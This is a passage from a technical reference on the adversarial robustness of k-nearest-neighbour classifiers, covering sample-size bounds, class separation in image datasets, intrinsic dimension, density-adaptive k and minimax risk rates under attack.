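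Kernel classifiers, in which every training point votes with a weight that falls with distance, can also fail to be robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that these classifiers are robust on separated classes if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance and the kernel's scale shrinks to zero. Their example of a kernel that fails is flawed, because its classifier mislabels the smaller class even without an attack.

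Suppose, for example, that each point's vote is weighted by the inverse square of its distance from the input. A tenth of the data sit at −1 and belong to class 0, and the rest sit at 1 and belong to class 1. For an input at −0.5, the class 1 points are three times as far away as the class 0 points, so each has a ninth of the weight, but there are nine times as many of them and the vote is tied. An attacker who starts at −1 has to move the input by only 0.5, compared with 1 for 1-NN.

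### A sample size for separated classes

Corollary A.3 of Wang and colleagues gives the sample size n needed for inputs in a noise-free version of the robust interior, whereas Corollary 14 gives no specific size. For every position x′ within the attacker's reach, the smallest ball around x′ that holds a share p of the data must contain only the input's own class. In r-separated data, an input meets this condition at attack radius a if the ball of radius 2(r − a) around it holds at least a share p of the data.

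With probability at least 1 − 2δ, k-NN is robust and correct at all these inputs if

n ≥ max(10⁴, c⁴ / ((k + 1)²p²)),

where c = 4(d + 1) + √(16(d + 1)² + 8(ln(8/δ) + k + 1)).

For 1-NN in two dimensions with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, c is about 26.2 and the formula gives 1.17 billion training points.

A direct count gives a much smaller sample size. Suppose 100 small balls cover the data and each holds 1 per cent of it. A sample of n points misses a given ball with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of missing at least one ball is at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls to 5 per cent at about 760 points.

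The comparison slightly favours the direct count, because that count only guarantees a training point within one ball's diameter of each input, while the corollary's proof requires one in every ball of mass p, wherever its centre is. If the data fill a region of the plane evenly, about 3,700 points are enough to meet this stricter requirement, ignoring the edges. The corollary's figure is still about 300,000 times larger.

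Most of the excess comes from simplifying the algebra. The proof rests on the inequality

p − 2β√p − 2β² ≥ (k + 1)/n,

where β is the same error term as in the theorem for growing k. Solved numerically, this inequality holds from about 127,000 points. Wang and colleagues rearrange it into a form that needs about 10 million, then replace ln 2n with the fourth root of n to get an explicit formula, which raises the figure to 1.17 billion.

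The rearrangement also contains a sign error, since it adds a multiple of (k + 1)/n instead of subtracting it. The required sample therefore shrinks as k rises, from 1.17 billion for k = 1 to about 320 million for k = 3, although finding more neighbours in the same ball cannot take less data. For small k the error is harmless because the formula still gives a far larger sample than necessary. For k = 20,000, however, it gives about 720,000 training points, so a ball with 1 per cent of the data would contain only about 7,200 of the 20,000 neighbours that vote, and k-NN would be wrong if the rest belonged to the opposite class.

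### Covers and training on perturbed points

A guarantee can also be stated in terms of how densely the sample covers the data. A training set is an s-cover if every position where data can occur is within distance s of a training point. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) assume that each class occupies its own surface, which may be curved and may have fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. The attacker can start anywhere on a surface and move off it.

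If the surfaces are 2r apart, 1-NN is correct everywhere within distance a of the data as long as s is at most 2(r − a) (Theorem 3). This again follows from the triangle inequality, applied to all positions at once. Unlike Corollary 14, the theorem covers every input, however rare.

Small errors in the positions of the training points do little damage. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that if each point may lie up to τ away from its surface, s only has to shrink by τ. A wrong label is much worse, because an attacker can exploit it by moving any input within reach towards the mislabelled point.

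They compare 1-NN with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on perturbed copies of the training points. In their idealised version, the classifier is correct within r of every training point but may give any label elsewhere. An attacked input can be as far as s + a from the nearest training point, so this classifier needs s to be at most r − a, which is half the limit for 1-NN.

Halving s requires many more points when the surfaces have many dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate the effect for two flat, parallel plates of m dimensions, a distance of 2 apart. For these plates, Pythagoras' theorem gives a better bound than the triangle inequality. 1-NN needs s to be at most 2√(1 − a), while the idealised classifier needs at most √(1 − a²). The idealised classifier therefore needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training points as 1-NN, which is twice as many for m = 2 and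 32 times as many for m = 10.

As with points on a line, moving an input perpendicular to its plate does not change which of the plate's training points is nearest, so the number of dimensions around the plates does not affect 1-NN. As that number grows, though, the balls used in adversarial training fill a smaller share of the space that the attacker can reach.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell test this with two 20-by-20 squares and 450 training points on a grid that is a 1-cover. Their volume bound implies that balls of radius 1 around these points cover at most 3.5 per cent of the space within 1 of the squares when d = 100, and 0.7 per cent when d = 500. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) repeats the argument and adds that the simulated attacker used in training cannot reach most of this space either.

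In the experiment, 1-NN made no errors at any attack radius. Neural networks trained on perturbed points became easier to attack as the number of dimensions rose, and even with 6,498 training points they were less robust than 1-NN with 450.

The test favours 1-NN because both squares have the same grid, which puts the 1-NN boundary exactly halfway between them. For an arbitrary 1-cover, the plate condition guarantees robustness only up to a shift of 0.75. The theoretical comparison also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, since a real network does not assign labels arbitrarily outside the balls.

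### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far images are from the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also satisfies the triangle inequality.

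They first set aside a handful of images. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet contained three such pairs. Both also had a few very noisy or mislabelled examples.

The table shows the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between training images of different classes. The fourth column, calculated for this reference, is this distance minus twice the attack radius, which is how close a training image of the right class must be for the cover condition to hold. The last column comes from a second measurement, in which they gave all the images random labels and averaged the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label.

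| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Neighbour needed within | Average distance with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.483 |

In all four datasets, images with different labels are more than twice the attack radius apart, so an attacker cannot move two of them to the same position. The classes therefore do not overlap in a way that would rule out a robust classifier for these images.

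Yang and colleagues prove that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with an astuteness of 1 at radius r. This classifier finds the nearest place where any class can occur and assigns that class's label. They point out that 1-NN differs because it can measure distances only to the training points. The two classifiers coincide only with unlimited data.

A learning method may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, and it classified 99.99 per cent of them correctly under attack. Without that access, their best network classified about 52 per cent correctly.

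*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that the gap can be this wide in principle. It constructs a family of distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier. One learning method achieves perfect accuracy on all of them, yet every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51 per cent. Corollary 14 guarantees robustness only once the sample is large enough for the particular distribution, and the required sample may be larger than anyone has.

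The last two columns of the table show how far these datasets are from a sufficient cover for 1-NN on raw pixels. With nine or ten classes, the nearest image usually has a different random label, so the last column is close to the average distance to the nearest training image of any class. On CIFAR-10 that distance is about 0.475, but the cover condition requires a neighbour of the right class within 0.150. The other three datasets also fail the condition, SVHN by a factor of more than eight.

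The cover condition uses the smallest separation in the dataset. Most images are much farther than that from other classes, but they are also far from their own class. With the true labels, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479, only slightly above the 0.475 for random labels. The difference t − s therefore averages at most about 0.004. The guaranteed shift is half that difference, so it averages at most about 0.002, far below the attack radius of 0.031. On MNIST the same calculation gives about 0.043, compared with an attack radius of 0.1.

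An actual attack may need a larger shift than the triangle inequality gives, because that bound is reached only if the attacker can move directly towards the wrong image and directly away from the right one at the same time. These figures therefore do not prove that 1-NN is fragile on images.

The measured separations could also shrink with more data, since adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance between its classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may contain images from different classes that are closer together than any in their samples.

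The calculation also assumes that 1-NN and the attacker use the same distance. If 1-NN uses straight-line distance, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 moves the image by about 1.7, and the separations in the table no longer give a useful guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for two concentric spheres in d dimensions, the boundary that best resists changes limited per coordinate gets closer to the inner sphere as d grows, with the straight-line gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√d.

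## Sparse regions and high dimension

k-NN always counts k votes, however far away the voters are. Where training points are sparse, it takes labels from a wide area, so a boundary between classes can affect inputs a long way from it. Where they are dense, the voters are close, but so are any wrong labels. The number of dimensions determines how strongly density changes these distances.

### How far away the voters are

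Let f be the density of the data around an input, which is the share of the distribution per unit of volume, and let V be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A ball of radius s around the input then holds a share of about fVs^d. Setting this share equal to k/n gives the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour:

s ≈ (k / (n f V))^(1/d).

In the plane, V is π. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the distance to the kth neighbour is 0.056 at density 1, as in the flipped-label square, and 0.56 at density 0.01. An attacker with r = 0.05 can therefore bring in voters from across a boundary only when the point is within 0.106 of it at density 1, or within 0.61 at density 0.01.

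The formula assumes that the density hardly changes within the ball, so it fails near edges and gaps in the data. The uniform bound that Wang and colleagues used for growing k doesn't need this assumption, so an attacker cannot find an unusual position whose neighbours are much farther away than expected from the distribution.

### Clusters that always lose the vote

With two classes and odd k, a k-NN classifier picks the class whose j-th nearest training point is closer to the input, where j = (k + 1)/2 is the number of votes needed to win. For k = 101, the vote is therefore equivalent to comparing the distances to each class's 51st nearest point.

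With k = 101, a class needs 51 votes to win. If an isolated cluster has only 40 training points and all the other training points around it belong to the other class, its class loses the vote 40 to 61. The classifier then mislabels every input in the cluster, even without an attacker and however far the cluster is from everything else. With 10 per cent of labels flipped at random, the cluster's class wins the vote about 0.3 per cent of the time. 1-NN would label most of these inputs correctly, and without label noise any odd k up to 79 would too.

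If k/n goes to zero as the training set grows, the cluster eventually has enough points to win the vote. A cluster that holds 0.4 per cent of the distribution has about 40 of 10,000 training points, too few for a majority when k = √n = 100. Without label noise, it reaches a majority at about 16,000 points, where k is 125 and the cluster has 63 votes.

The triangle-inequality guarantee for 1-NN extends to comparing the j-th nearest points of each class. Let S be the distance from an input to the j-th nearest point of its own class, and T the distance to the j-th nearest point of the other class. No shift shorter than (T − S)/2 changes the label. Raising k increases both S and T. If the input lies in a small cluster of its own class, S jumps once j exceeds the number of points in the cluster, and the guarantee disappears.

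### Wrong labels in dense regions

For small k, sparse data can improve robustness. The table, calculated for this reference, uses 10,000 training points in the plane, with a tenth of the labels flipped and no class boundary nearby. The last column is the chance that 1-NN mislabels some point within 0.05 of an input.

| Density | Distance to the 100th neighbour | Average distance to the nearest wrong label | Voronoi cells within 0.05 | Chance of a wrong 1-NN label within 0.05 |
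|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.016 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 15 | about 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 4 | about 33% |

At density 1, an attacker can choose among about 100 cells, about ten of which have the wrong label. At density 0.01, the attacker has only about four to choose from. 1-NN is therefore most fragile in the densest regions, while 100-NN does worst in the sparsest ones, where the neighbours it uses may belong to another class. Any single k for the whole space is a compromise between the two.

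### Moving an input to where there are no data

k-NN also labels positions where no data occur, and an attacker can move an input there. If the empty space is a gap between two classes, the boundary for 1-NN lies roughly halfway across. A larger k moves it towards the sparser class, whose j-th nearest point is farther back from the edge of the gap. Take two noise-free classes on a line with a gap of 0.2 between them, and let n = 10,000 and k = 101. If one class has density 0.1 and the other density 1, their 51st points lie 0.051 and 0.005 behind their edges. The boundary is then 0.077 from the sparse class instead of 0.1. At density 0.02, the 51st point of the sparse class lies 0.255 back, and the boundary falls inside that class. Inputs within 0.025 of its edge get the wrong label even if nobody moves them.

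Empty space around a surface is less dangerous. As with the parallel plates, moving an input straight off a flat surface does not change the order of the surface's training points by distance, so the vote stays the same for every k. On a sphere, moving an input straight inwards also preserves this order until the input reaches the centre.

Other classifiers can be weak in directions that lead off the data surface, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider this weakness a key source of adversarial examples. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, for two-layer neural networks, extra dimensions around the data make attacks off the surface easier without affecting ordinary accuracy.

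k-NN pays for its protection in other ways. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, note that its accuracy is low on most real-world datasets. They therefore apply it to features computed by a neural network instead of to raw pixels, which lets an attacker exploit the network as well.

### A cleaned training set and its density condition

Wang and colleagues propose a way to classify by the single nearest training point, as 1-NN does, without 1-NN's weakness to wrong labels. Their method finds the majority label among the neighbours of each training point and accepts it only if its share exceeds one half by more than a margin Δ. It marks a point as reliable if the point's own label matches the accepted majority label there and at every training point within a distance r. It then keeps all the reliable points, adds as many others as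 it can without leaving two points with different labels within r of each other, and runs 1-NN on the points it kept.

Each poll uses 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² neighbours, where δ is the allowed failure probability. This number grows only like log n.

Theorem 4.2 covers inputs that meet two conditions, where τ is a small distance chosen for the analysis. The input must lie in the robust interior for radius r + τ, and the ball of radius τ around it must hold a share of the data of at least

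(2C₀/n)(d log n + log(1/δ)),

where C₀ is an unspecified constant. The second condition ensures that a correctly labelled, reliable training point remains within τ of the input. Taking C₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the ball must hold about 43 of 10,000 training points in the plane. That requires τ to be 0.037 at density 1 and 0.37 at density 0.01. In 784 dimensions with 2,000 training points, the required share would be about six times the whole distribution, so no input could qualify.

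For inputs that meet both conditions, the printed theorem gives a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ, which is too high. If two remaining points with different labels are just over r apart and nothing lies between them, the 1-NN boundary runs halfway between them, so an input at one of them has a robustness radius of only about r/2. The error arises because the proof covers only positions within τ of the input. A calculation made for this reference, using the triangle inequality, gives r/2 − τ instead. Cleaning with r = 0.2 then guarantees a radius of 0.063 at density 1 and nothing at density 0.01.

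The margin condition also has to be stricter, with η above ½ + 2Δ. If η is only just above ½ + Δ, about half of the polls fail to exceed that threshold, so few points count as reliable. In the flipped-label square, where η is 0.1 or 0.9, the stricter condition means Δ has to be just under 0.2, and each poll uses about 970 of the 10,000 points. Although the final classifier uses only one neighbour, the cleaning step uses labels from points up to 0.18 away.

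The polls can also erase small clusters. Suppose the isolated cluster of 40 points is less than r across and more than r from the other class. Without label noise, the polls wrongly return the other class, so no point in the cluster counts as reliable. The method still keeps all 40 because none of them conflicts with any other point, and 1-NN labels the cluster correctly. If four of the labels are wrong, those four agree with the polls and count as reliable. The method then has to delete the 36 correctly labelled points, and 1-NN gives the whole cluster the wrong label.

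### Local intrinsic dimension

Density describes how much data lie near a point. Local intrinsic dimension describes how fast that amount grows with distance. Let F(s) be the share of the data within distance s of a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give the definition as the limit of

s F′(s) / F(s)

as s goes to zero, where F′ is the rate at which F increases. In the plane, F(s) is fπs² and the ratio is 2. The density f cancels out, so sparse and dense parts of the plane have the same intrinsic dimension. A flat sheet of data in a space of 784 dimensions also has an intrinsic dimension of 2. In practice, researchers estimate the value from the distances to the nearest neighbours.

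Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied attacks on 1-NN in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They proved that the expected noise needed to make a test point's k-th nearest neighbour its nearest one shrinks as the intrinsic dimension rises. Their follow-up, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), extends the analysis to search systems that return the items most similar to a query. It covers moves towards a target and away from it, and considers both the target's rank among the query's neighbours and the query's rank among the target's.

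The main formula follows from the distance formula above. Distances grow like k^(1/ℓ), where ℓ is the intrinsic dimension. To move from rank k₁ to a better rank k₂, a training point therefore has to come closer by a fraction of about

1 − (k₂/k₁)^(1/ℓ)

of its original distance. For large ℓ, this is close to ln(k₁/k₂)/ℓ. Teddy Furon, a co-author of the 2020 paper, derived the full limiting distribution of this fraction in a shorter proof, *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers* (2020). As ℓ rises, the fraction becomes smaller on average and also varies less from case to case.

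The exponent 1/ℓ also makes distances shrink slowly as the sample grows. With 100 times as much data, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks by a factor of 100^(1/ℓ), which is also the ratio of the 100th-neighbour distance to the nearest-neighbour distance in the original sample. The table gives both effects, and its last column uses Furon's limiting distribution.

| Intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve all neighbour distances | Reduction in distances from 100 times as much data | Average reduction that makes the 100th neighbour the nearest |
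|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 37% | 40% |
| 100 | 10³⁰ times | 4.5% | 5% |

In high dimension, collecting more data hardly brings points with either right or wrong labels closer. All the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, so a small relative change can reorder them. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the nearest wrongly labelled point has an average rank of 10. For an intrinsic dimension of 100, that point has to be only about 2 per cent closer to rank first, compared with 68 per cent in two dimensions.

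### What the theorem assumes

Furon assumes that the distances from the query to the data points are independent draws from one distribution, and that the share of data within a small distance s grows roughly as s^ℓ. He also keeps the two ranks fixed as the number of points goes to infinity. His proof moves a data point straight towards the query. An attacker moves the query instead, which changes its distance to every training point at once, so the shift needed to fool a classifier can differ from the one the formula gives.

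The theorem does not take labels into account. If the 100 nearest neighbours all belong to the input's own class, an attacker gains nothing by reordering them. The theorem also concerns the rank of a single point, which matters most for 1-NN because the nearest neighbour alone decides the label. At k = 101, moving one point into the k nearest neighbours usually changes the vote count by one.

The formula gives a fraction of the neighbour's distance, whereas an attack radius is an absolute distance. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. By a rough calculation made for this reference, a typical input in 100 dimensions is about 3.2 from its nearest neighbour and about 3.5 from its 100th. This gap of about 0.35 stays about the same in 1,000 dimensions, because typical distances grow like the square root of the dimension. An attacker with a fixed radius of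 0.05 therefore gains little from the extra dimensions, although the gap shrinks as a share of the distances.

These fractions are also far from the theoretical limit. The gap is about 10 per cent of the distance to the 100th neighbour in 100 dimensions and 3 per cent in 1,000, compared with 5 and 0.5 per cent in the limit. Reaching the limit would take a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension.

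Experiments support the theorem as a description of neighbour ranks. Amsaleg and colleagues (2017) tested it on synthetic and real data. In a longer version of his note, Furon compared his distribution with six collections of feature vectors, some with about a billion entries. The two image collections, CIFAR and ImageNet, deviated from it by about 0.03 after he rescaled the results to an intrinsic dimension of 10. He attributes this to their size, since simulations with a million points showed a similar deviation.

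The model failed on three of the larger collections when the task was to move the 100th neighbour to first place: very large shifts were more common than it predicted. Furon suspects that these collections contain near-copies of some queries, which are hard to displace because they lie much closer than the other neighbours. The problem disappeared when the target rank was 10 instead of 1. None of these tests measured how often a classifier's label changed. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) similarly complain, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, that researchers have rarely tested the assumptions behind geometric explanations of adversarial examples in neural networks.

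A high estimate of intrinsic dimension does not by itself show that k-NN is fragile. Ma and colleagues found higher estimates at adversarial examples for neural networks than at ordinary inputs, and used the difference to detect attacks. But moving an input straight off a flat surface also raises the estimate. If the surface has m dimensions and the input's k-th neighbour is at distance s, moving the input by h changes the ratio sF′(s)/F(s) to m(1 + h²/s²), evaluated at the input's new position and its new distance to that neighbour. In the square, with k = 100 and h = 0.05, the ratio rises from 2 to about 3.6, although the neighbours and their votes stay the same.

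### Letting k follow the density

Since dense regions allow a large k and sparse regions call for a small one, k can vary with position. Zhao and Lai (2019), in *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, count the training points within a fixed distance A of the test input. If there are m of them, the rule sets

k = ⌊K m^q⌋ + 1,

where K is a constant and the brackets mean rounding down. The best exponent q is 4/(d + 4), which is 2/3 in the plane. The choice of A and K does not affect how fast the excess risk shrinks as the sample grows.

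Zhao and Lai prove that this rule achieves the best possible rate for a wide range of distributions, including those whose density approaches zero without reaching it. Ordinary k-NN, which uses the same k everywhere, can be slower on such distributions because neighbours in the thin tails are too far away. An earlier method also varied k but needed to know the density. The count m estimates the density only crudely, but well enough to achieve the optimal rate.

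Their theorems concern accuracy, and nobody seems to have published a robustness theorem for this rule. Its choices of k are not well suited to resisting attacks. With n = 10,000, A = 0.1 and K = 1, it uses about 47 neighbours at density 1 and three at density 0.01. This puts the farthest voter in the sparse region about 0.10 away instead of 0.56, but if a tenth of the labels are wrong, a vote of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. An attacker with r = 0.05 can reach about nine different sets of three neighbours in that region, so the chance that at least one gives a wrong vote is up to a quarter, compared with practically zero in the dense region. To outvote random errors, k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of neighbour sets the attacker can reach, so it should vary much less with density than accuracy requires.

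Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem on weighted votes nearly covers the rule, but its condition on the largest weight fails where no training point lies within A of the input, because m is then zero and the rule uses k = 1. In the flipped-label square, an attacker who can move an input more than A outside the square is therefore attacking plain 1-NN, which is fully exposed to wrong labels, so the rule is not neighbourhood consistent there. If r is smaller than A, the attacker cannot move an input that far, and k grows like a power of n everywhere the input can be moved.

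By an argument made for this reference, a lower limit on k that grows slightly faster than log n would satisfy the theorem's conditions where η is continuous. One such limit is log n times log log n, which is about 20 at n = 10,000. Raising k to this limit would increase the distance to the farthest voter from 0.10 to 0.25 in the region with density 0.01.

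## Finite-sample rates and the choice of k for a given attack radius

The theorems on growing k cover only inputs in the robust interior, and they do not determine how many inputs lie outside it. Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, object that such an analysis ignores the area near the class boundary, where errors are most likely. A convergence rate takes every input into account and describes how fast the excess risk falls as the sample size n grows, and how much an attack of radius r adds to it. The rates also suggest how large k should be for a given r.

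### Smoothness and margin

The rates depend on two properties of the label probability η. The smoothness β describes how fast η can change. For β up to 1, it means that

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)^β

for some constant L. If β = 1, η has a bounded slope. A smaller β allows steeper changes over short distances. For β above 1, the derivatives of η must exist and change gradually too.

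The margin exponent α measures how rarely inputs fall where the two labels are almost equally likely. The share of inputs with η within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^α. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, this share is 2t, so α is 1. If η instead flattens out where it crosses one half, with |η(x) − ½| = (x − ½)², the share is 2√t, so α is ½.

When β is at most 1 and η crosses one half inside the data, αβ cannot exceed 1. Points within a small distance s of the crossing have η within Ls^β of one half, so the share of inputs with η that close to one half cannot shrink faster than s.

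The flipped-label square does not fit this framework because its η jumps at the centre line and so has no smoothness β. Every α is allowed, since η is never within 0.4 of one half.

Without an attacker, the best rate follows from a short argument. The share of votes for class 1 differs from η(x) by about 1/√k because of label noise and by up to about (k/n)^(β/d) because the neighbours are some distance away. The two errors balance when k is of order n^(2β/(2β+d)), and each is then of order δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). The vote is usually wrong only where η is within about δ of one half, which is true of a share δ^α of inputs. A wrong vote there costs at most about 2δ in accuracy, because either label is almost equally likely. The excess risk is therefore of order

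δ^(1+α) = n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, proved that if the density of the data is bounded above and away from zero, no classifier can improve on this rate for all distributions with the given α and β. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta proved that k-NN achieves this rate.

### Perturbations fixed in advance

Xing and colleagues study two kinds of perturbation, neither of which depends on the training sample. The first moves each test input a distance r in a random direction. The second is chosen by an attacker who knows η but not the fitted classifier. If η(x) is above one half, the attacker moves x to the point within distance r where η is lowest, and otherwise to the point where it is highest.

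For β up to 1, the excess risk of k-NN under either perturbation is of order

max(n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), r^(β(1+α))).

(Xing and colleagues write α for smoothness and β for the margin exponent.) Moving the input by r changes η by at most about r^β, so it acts like an extra estimation error of that size. Replacing δ with r^β in the argument above gives the second term.

The 2020 version includes a proof that no classifier has a better rate, but the abstract of the version published in 2021 describes the match between k-NN and the best possible rate only as heuristic.

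These perturbations give no reason to raise k. By the bounds in the proof, once r exceeds n^(−1/(2β+d)), any k between about r^(−2β) and nr^d achieves the rate. The k that is best for accuracy lies in this range. In two dimensions with β = 1, r = 0.05 and a million training points, the range runs from about 400 to 2,500, which includes the usual choice of √n = 1,000. In Xing and colleagues' formula, k even falls slightly as r increases.

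They also work out the constants for a smooth η that crosses one half with a non-zero slope. The perturbation then adds a term proportional to r², and comparing their two formulas shows that this term is 2d times larger for the attack than for random shifts. The general rate matches the attack term when α = 1 and β = 1, because even a very smooth η changes by an amount proportional to r over a distance r. They suggest α = 1 and β = 2, but that would give r⁴.

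Training on randomly shifted copies of the data does not help k-NN against small random shifts. Xing and colleagues prove that k-NN has the same excess risk in the limit whether it is trained on the shifted copies or the original data, measured against the best classifier for shifted inputs.

The same analysis shows that cleaning the training labels adds error. Suppose k-NN relabels every training point and 1-NN then classifies new inputs. This is equivalent to moving each input to its nearest training point and applying k-NN there. The distance moved is of order n^(−1/d), which adds an error of order n^(−2/d). For smooth η in more than four dimensions, this is larger than the error of ordinary k-NN, which is of order n^(−4/(d+4)).

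### What the label is worth to an attacker

The attacker in the definition of astuteness also has the advantage of knowing the fitted classifier and the label of the particular input. Knowing the label helps even against the Bayes classifier, which has no accidental weak spots.

Suppose η(x) = x on the line from 0 to 1, with attack radius r = 0.05. An input at 0.52 has label 1 with probability 0.52. An attacker who knows only η always moves it to 0.47, where the Bayes classifier predicts 0 and is still right 48 per cent of the time. An attacker who also knows the label causes an error every time by moving the input to 0.47 if the label is 1 and leaving it at 0.52, where the classifier predicts 1, if the label is 0.

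Averaged over all inputs, the error of the Bayes classifier rises by 0.0025 under random shifts, by 0.005 under the attack based on η alone and by 0.0525 under the attack based on the label. These figures were calculated for this reference. The first two increases are proportional to r² and the third is roughly proportional to r, so the ratio of the third to each of the others grows as r shrinks.

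### Splitting the adversarial risk

Zhang and colleagues derive rates for the stronger attacker. They start from the bound at the beginning of this reference, by which the adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of the ordinary excess risk and the boundary susceptibility, and at least half that sum. The proof considers one input x at a time. Let Δ be the distance between η(x) and ½, so the Bayes error at x is ½ − Δ.

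- If the classifier gives the same label everywhere within r of x, the attacker can change nothing. The excess is 0 if that label agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2Δ if it does not. This is the ordinary excess risk at x, and the boundary susceptibility there is 0.
- If both labels occur within r of x, the attacker can always produce the wrong one. The error is 1, so the excess is 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ. The boundary susceptibility at x is 1 and the ordinary excess risk is 0 or 2Δ, so their sum lies between 1 and 1 + 2Δ. Since Δ is at most ½, the excess is no more than this sum and no less than half of it.

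Averaging over all inputs proves the bound. It holds for every classifier and distribution, so it applies directly to k-NN. The ordinary part is already known for k-NN, so only the boundary susceptibility remains to be worked out.

### The best possible rate under attack

Zhang and colleagues assume that the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the attacker stays inside the cube. They also require αβ to be at most d, and α to be at most 1 if β is 1 or more. The lowest adversarial excess risk that any method can guarantee for all such distributions is then of order

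n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r),

where the attack term ψ(r) depends on αβ:

| Case | Attack term ψ(r) |
|---|---|
| αβ below 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ equal to 1, β above 1 | r log(e/r) |
| αβ above 1, or equal to 1 with β at most 1 | r |

The attack term does not depend on n. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the distribution is known exactly.

The change at αβ = 1 comes from the number of boundaries. Suppose η repeatedly crosses one half, forming stripes of width h in which it differs from one half by about h^β. The margin condition limits the total share of data in these stripes to about h^(αβ), so there can be about h^(αβ−1) of them. As the stripes get thinner, this number grows without limit if αβ is below 1, but if αβ is above 1 the number of boundaries stays bounded, and each exposes a share of inputs proportional to r.

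The lower bound comes from the loss a classifier must incur around each stripe of width h. If it gives the stripe and its surroundings one label, it loses about h^β × h = h^(β+1) in ordinary accuracy. If it uses both labels, it creates a boundary that exposes a stretch of length about r to attack. The loss per stripe is therefore at least about the smaller of h^(β+1) and r. The two are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)), and multiplying r by the number of stripes of this width gives the attack term.

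For example, with β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, the critical width is 0.01 and there can be ten such stripes. Ignoring constants, the attack then increases the risk by 0.001, ten times the increase with a single boundary.

The matching upper bound uses a classifier that smooths the data at a chosen width h. Smoothing removes stripes much thinner than h, and the remaining boundaries expose about r × h^(αβ−1) of the inputs. Removing the stripes costs about h^(β(1+α)) in accuracy. These costs balance at the same critical width, but h must also be large enough to average out label noise. The smoothing width is therefore

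max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), r^(1/(β+1))).

Regression needs less smoothing than classification because a shift of r changes a smooth prediction only a little, whereas it can turn a correct class label into a wrong one. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), an earlier paper by Peng and Yang, the part of the width that depends on the attack is only of order r.

For αβ below 1, the attack begins to dominate once r exceeds about n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). In two dimensions, with β = 1 and a million training points, this radius is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for attacks fixed in advance.

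The smoothness of η may also differ between directions. The first term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, but the attack term depends only on the smallest, so making η smoother in the other directions does not improve it. The best smoothing widths also differ between directions. With β = ½ in one direction, β = 1 in the other and r = 0.01, the attack requires widths of about 0.05 and 0.22 respectively. k-NN uses the same distance in every direction, so it could match these widths only if the inputs were rescaled first.

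### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A larger smoothing width removes boundaries but can reduce ordinary accuracy. For β up to 1 and αβ below 1, Zhang and colleagues calculate the best adversarial rate for a classifier whose ordinary excess risk may not exceed a budget ε. The budget must be at least a constant multiple of the best ordinary rate, since no classifier can meet a much smaller one. Besides that ordinary rate, the adversarial risk contains an attack term with three ranges:

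| Budget for ordinary excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| ε up to r^(β(1+α)) | r^(αβ) |
| between these limits | r × ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) |
| ε above r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |

For a budget ε in the middle range, the widest stripes the classifier can ignore have width h, where h^(β(1+α)) = ε. The remaining boundaries expose a fraction r × h^(αβ−1) of the inputs to attack. If the budget is below this range, the classifier has to keep stripes thinner than r, so an attacker can flip the label almost anywhere in the striped area. If the budget is above it, extra smoothing no longer helps.

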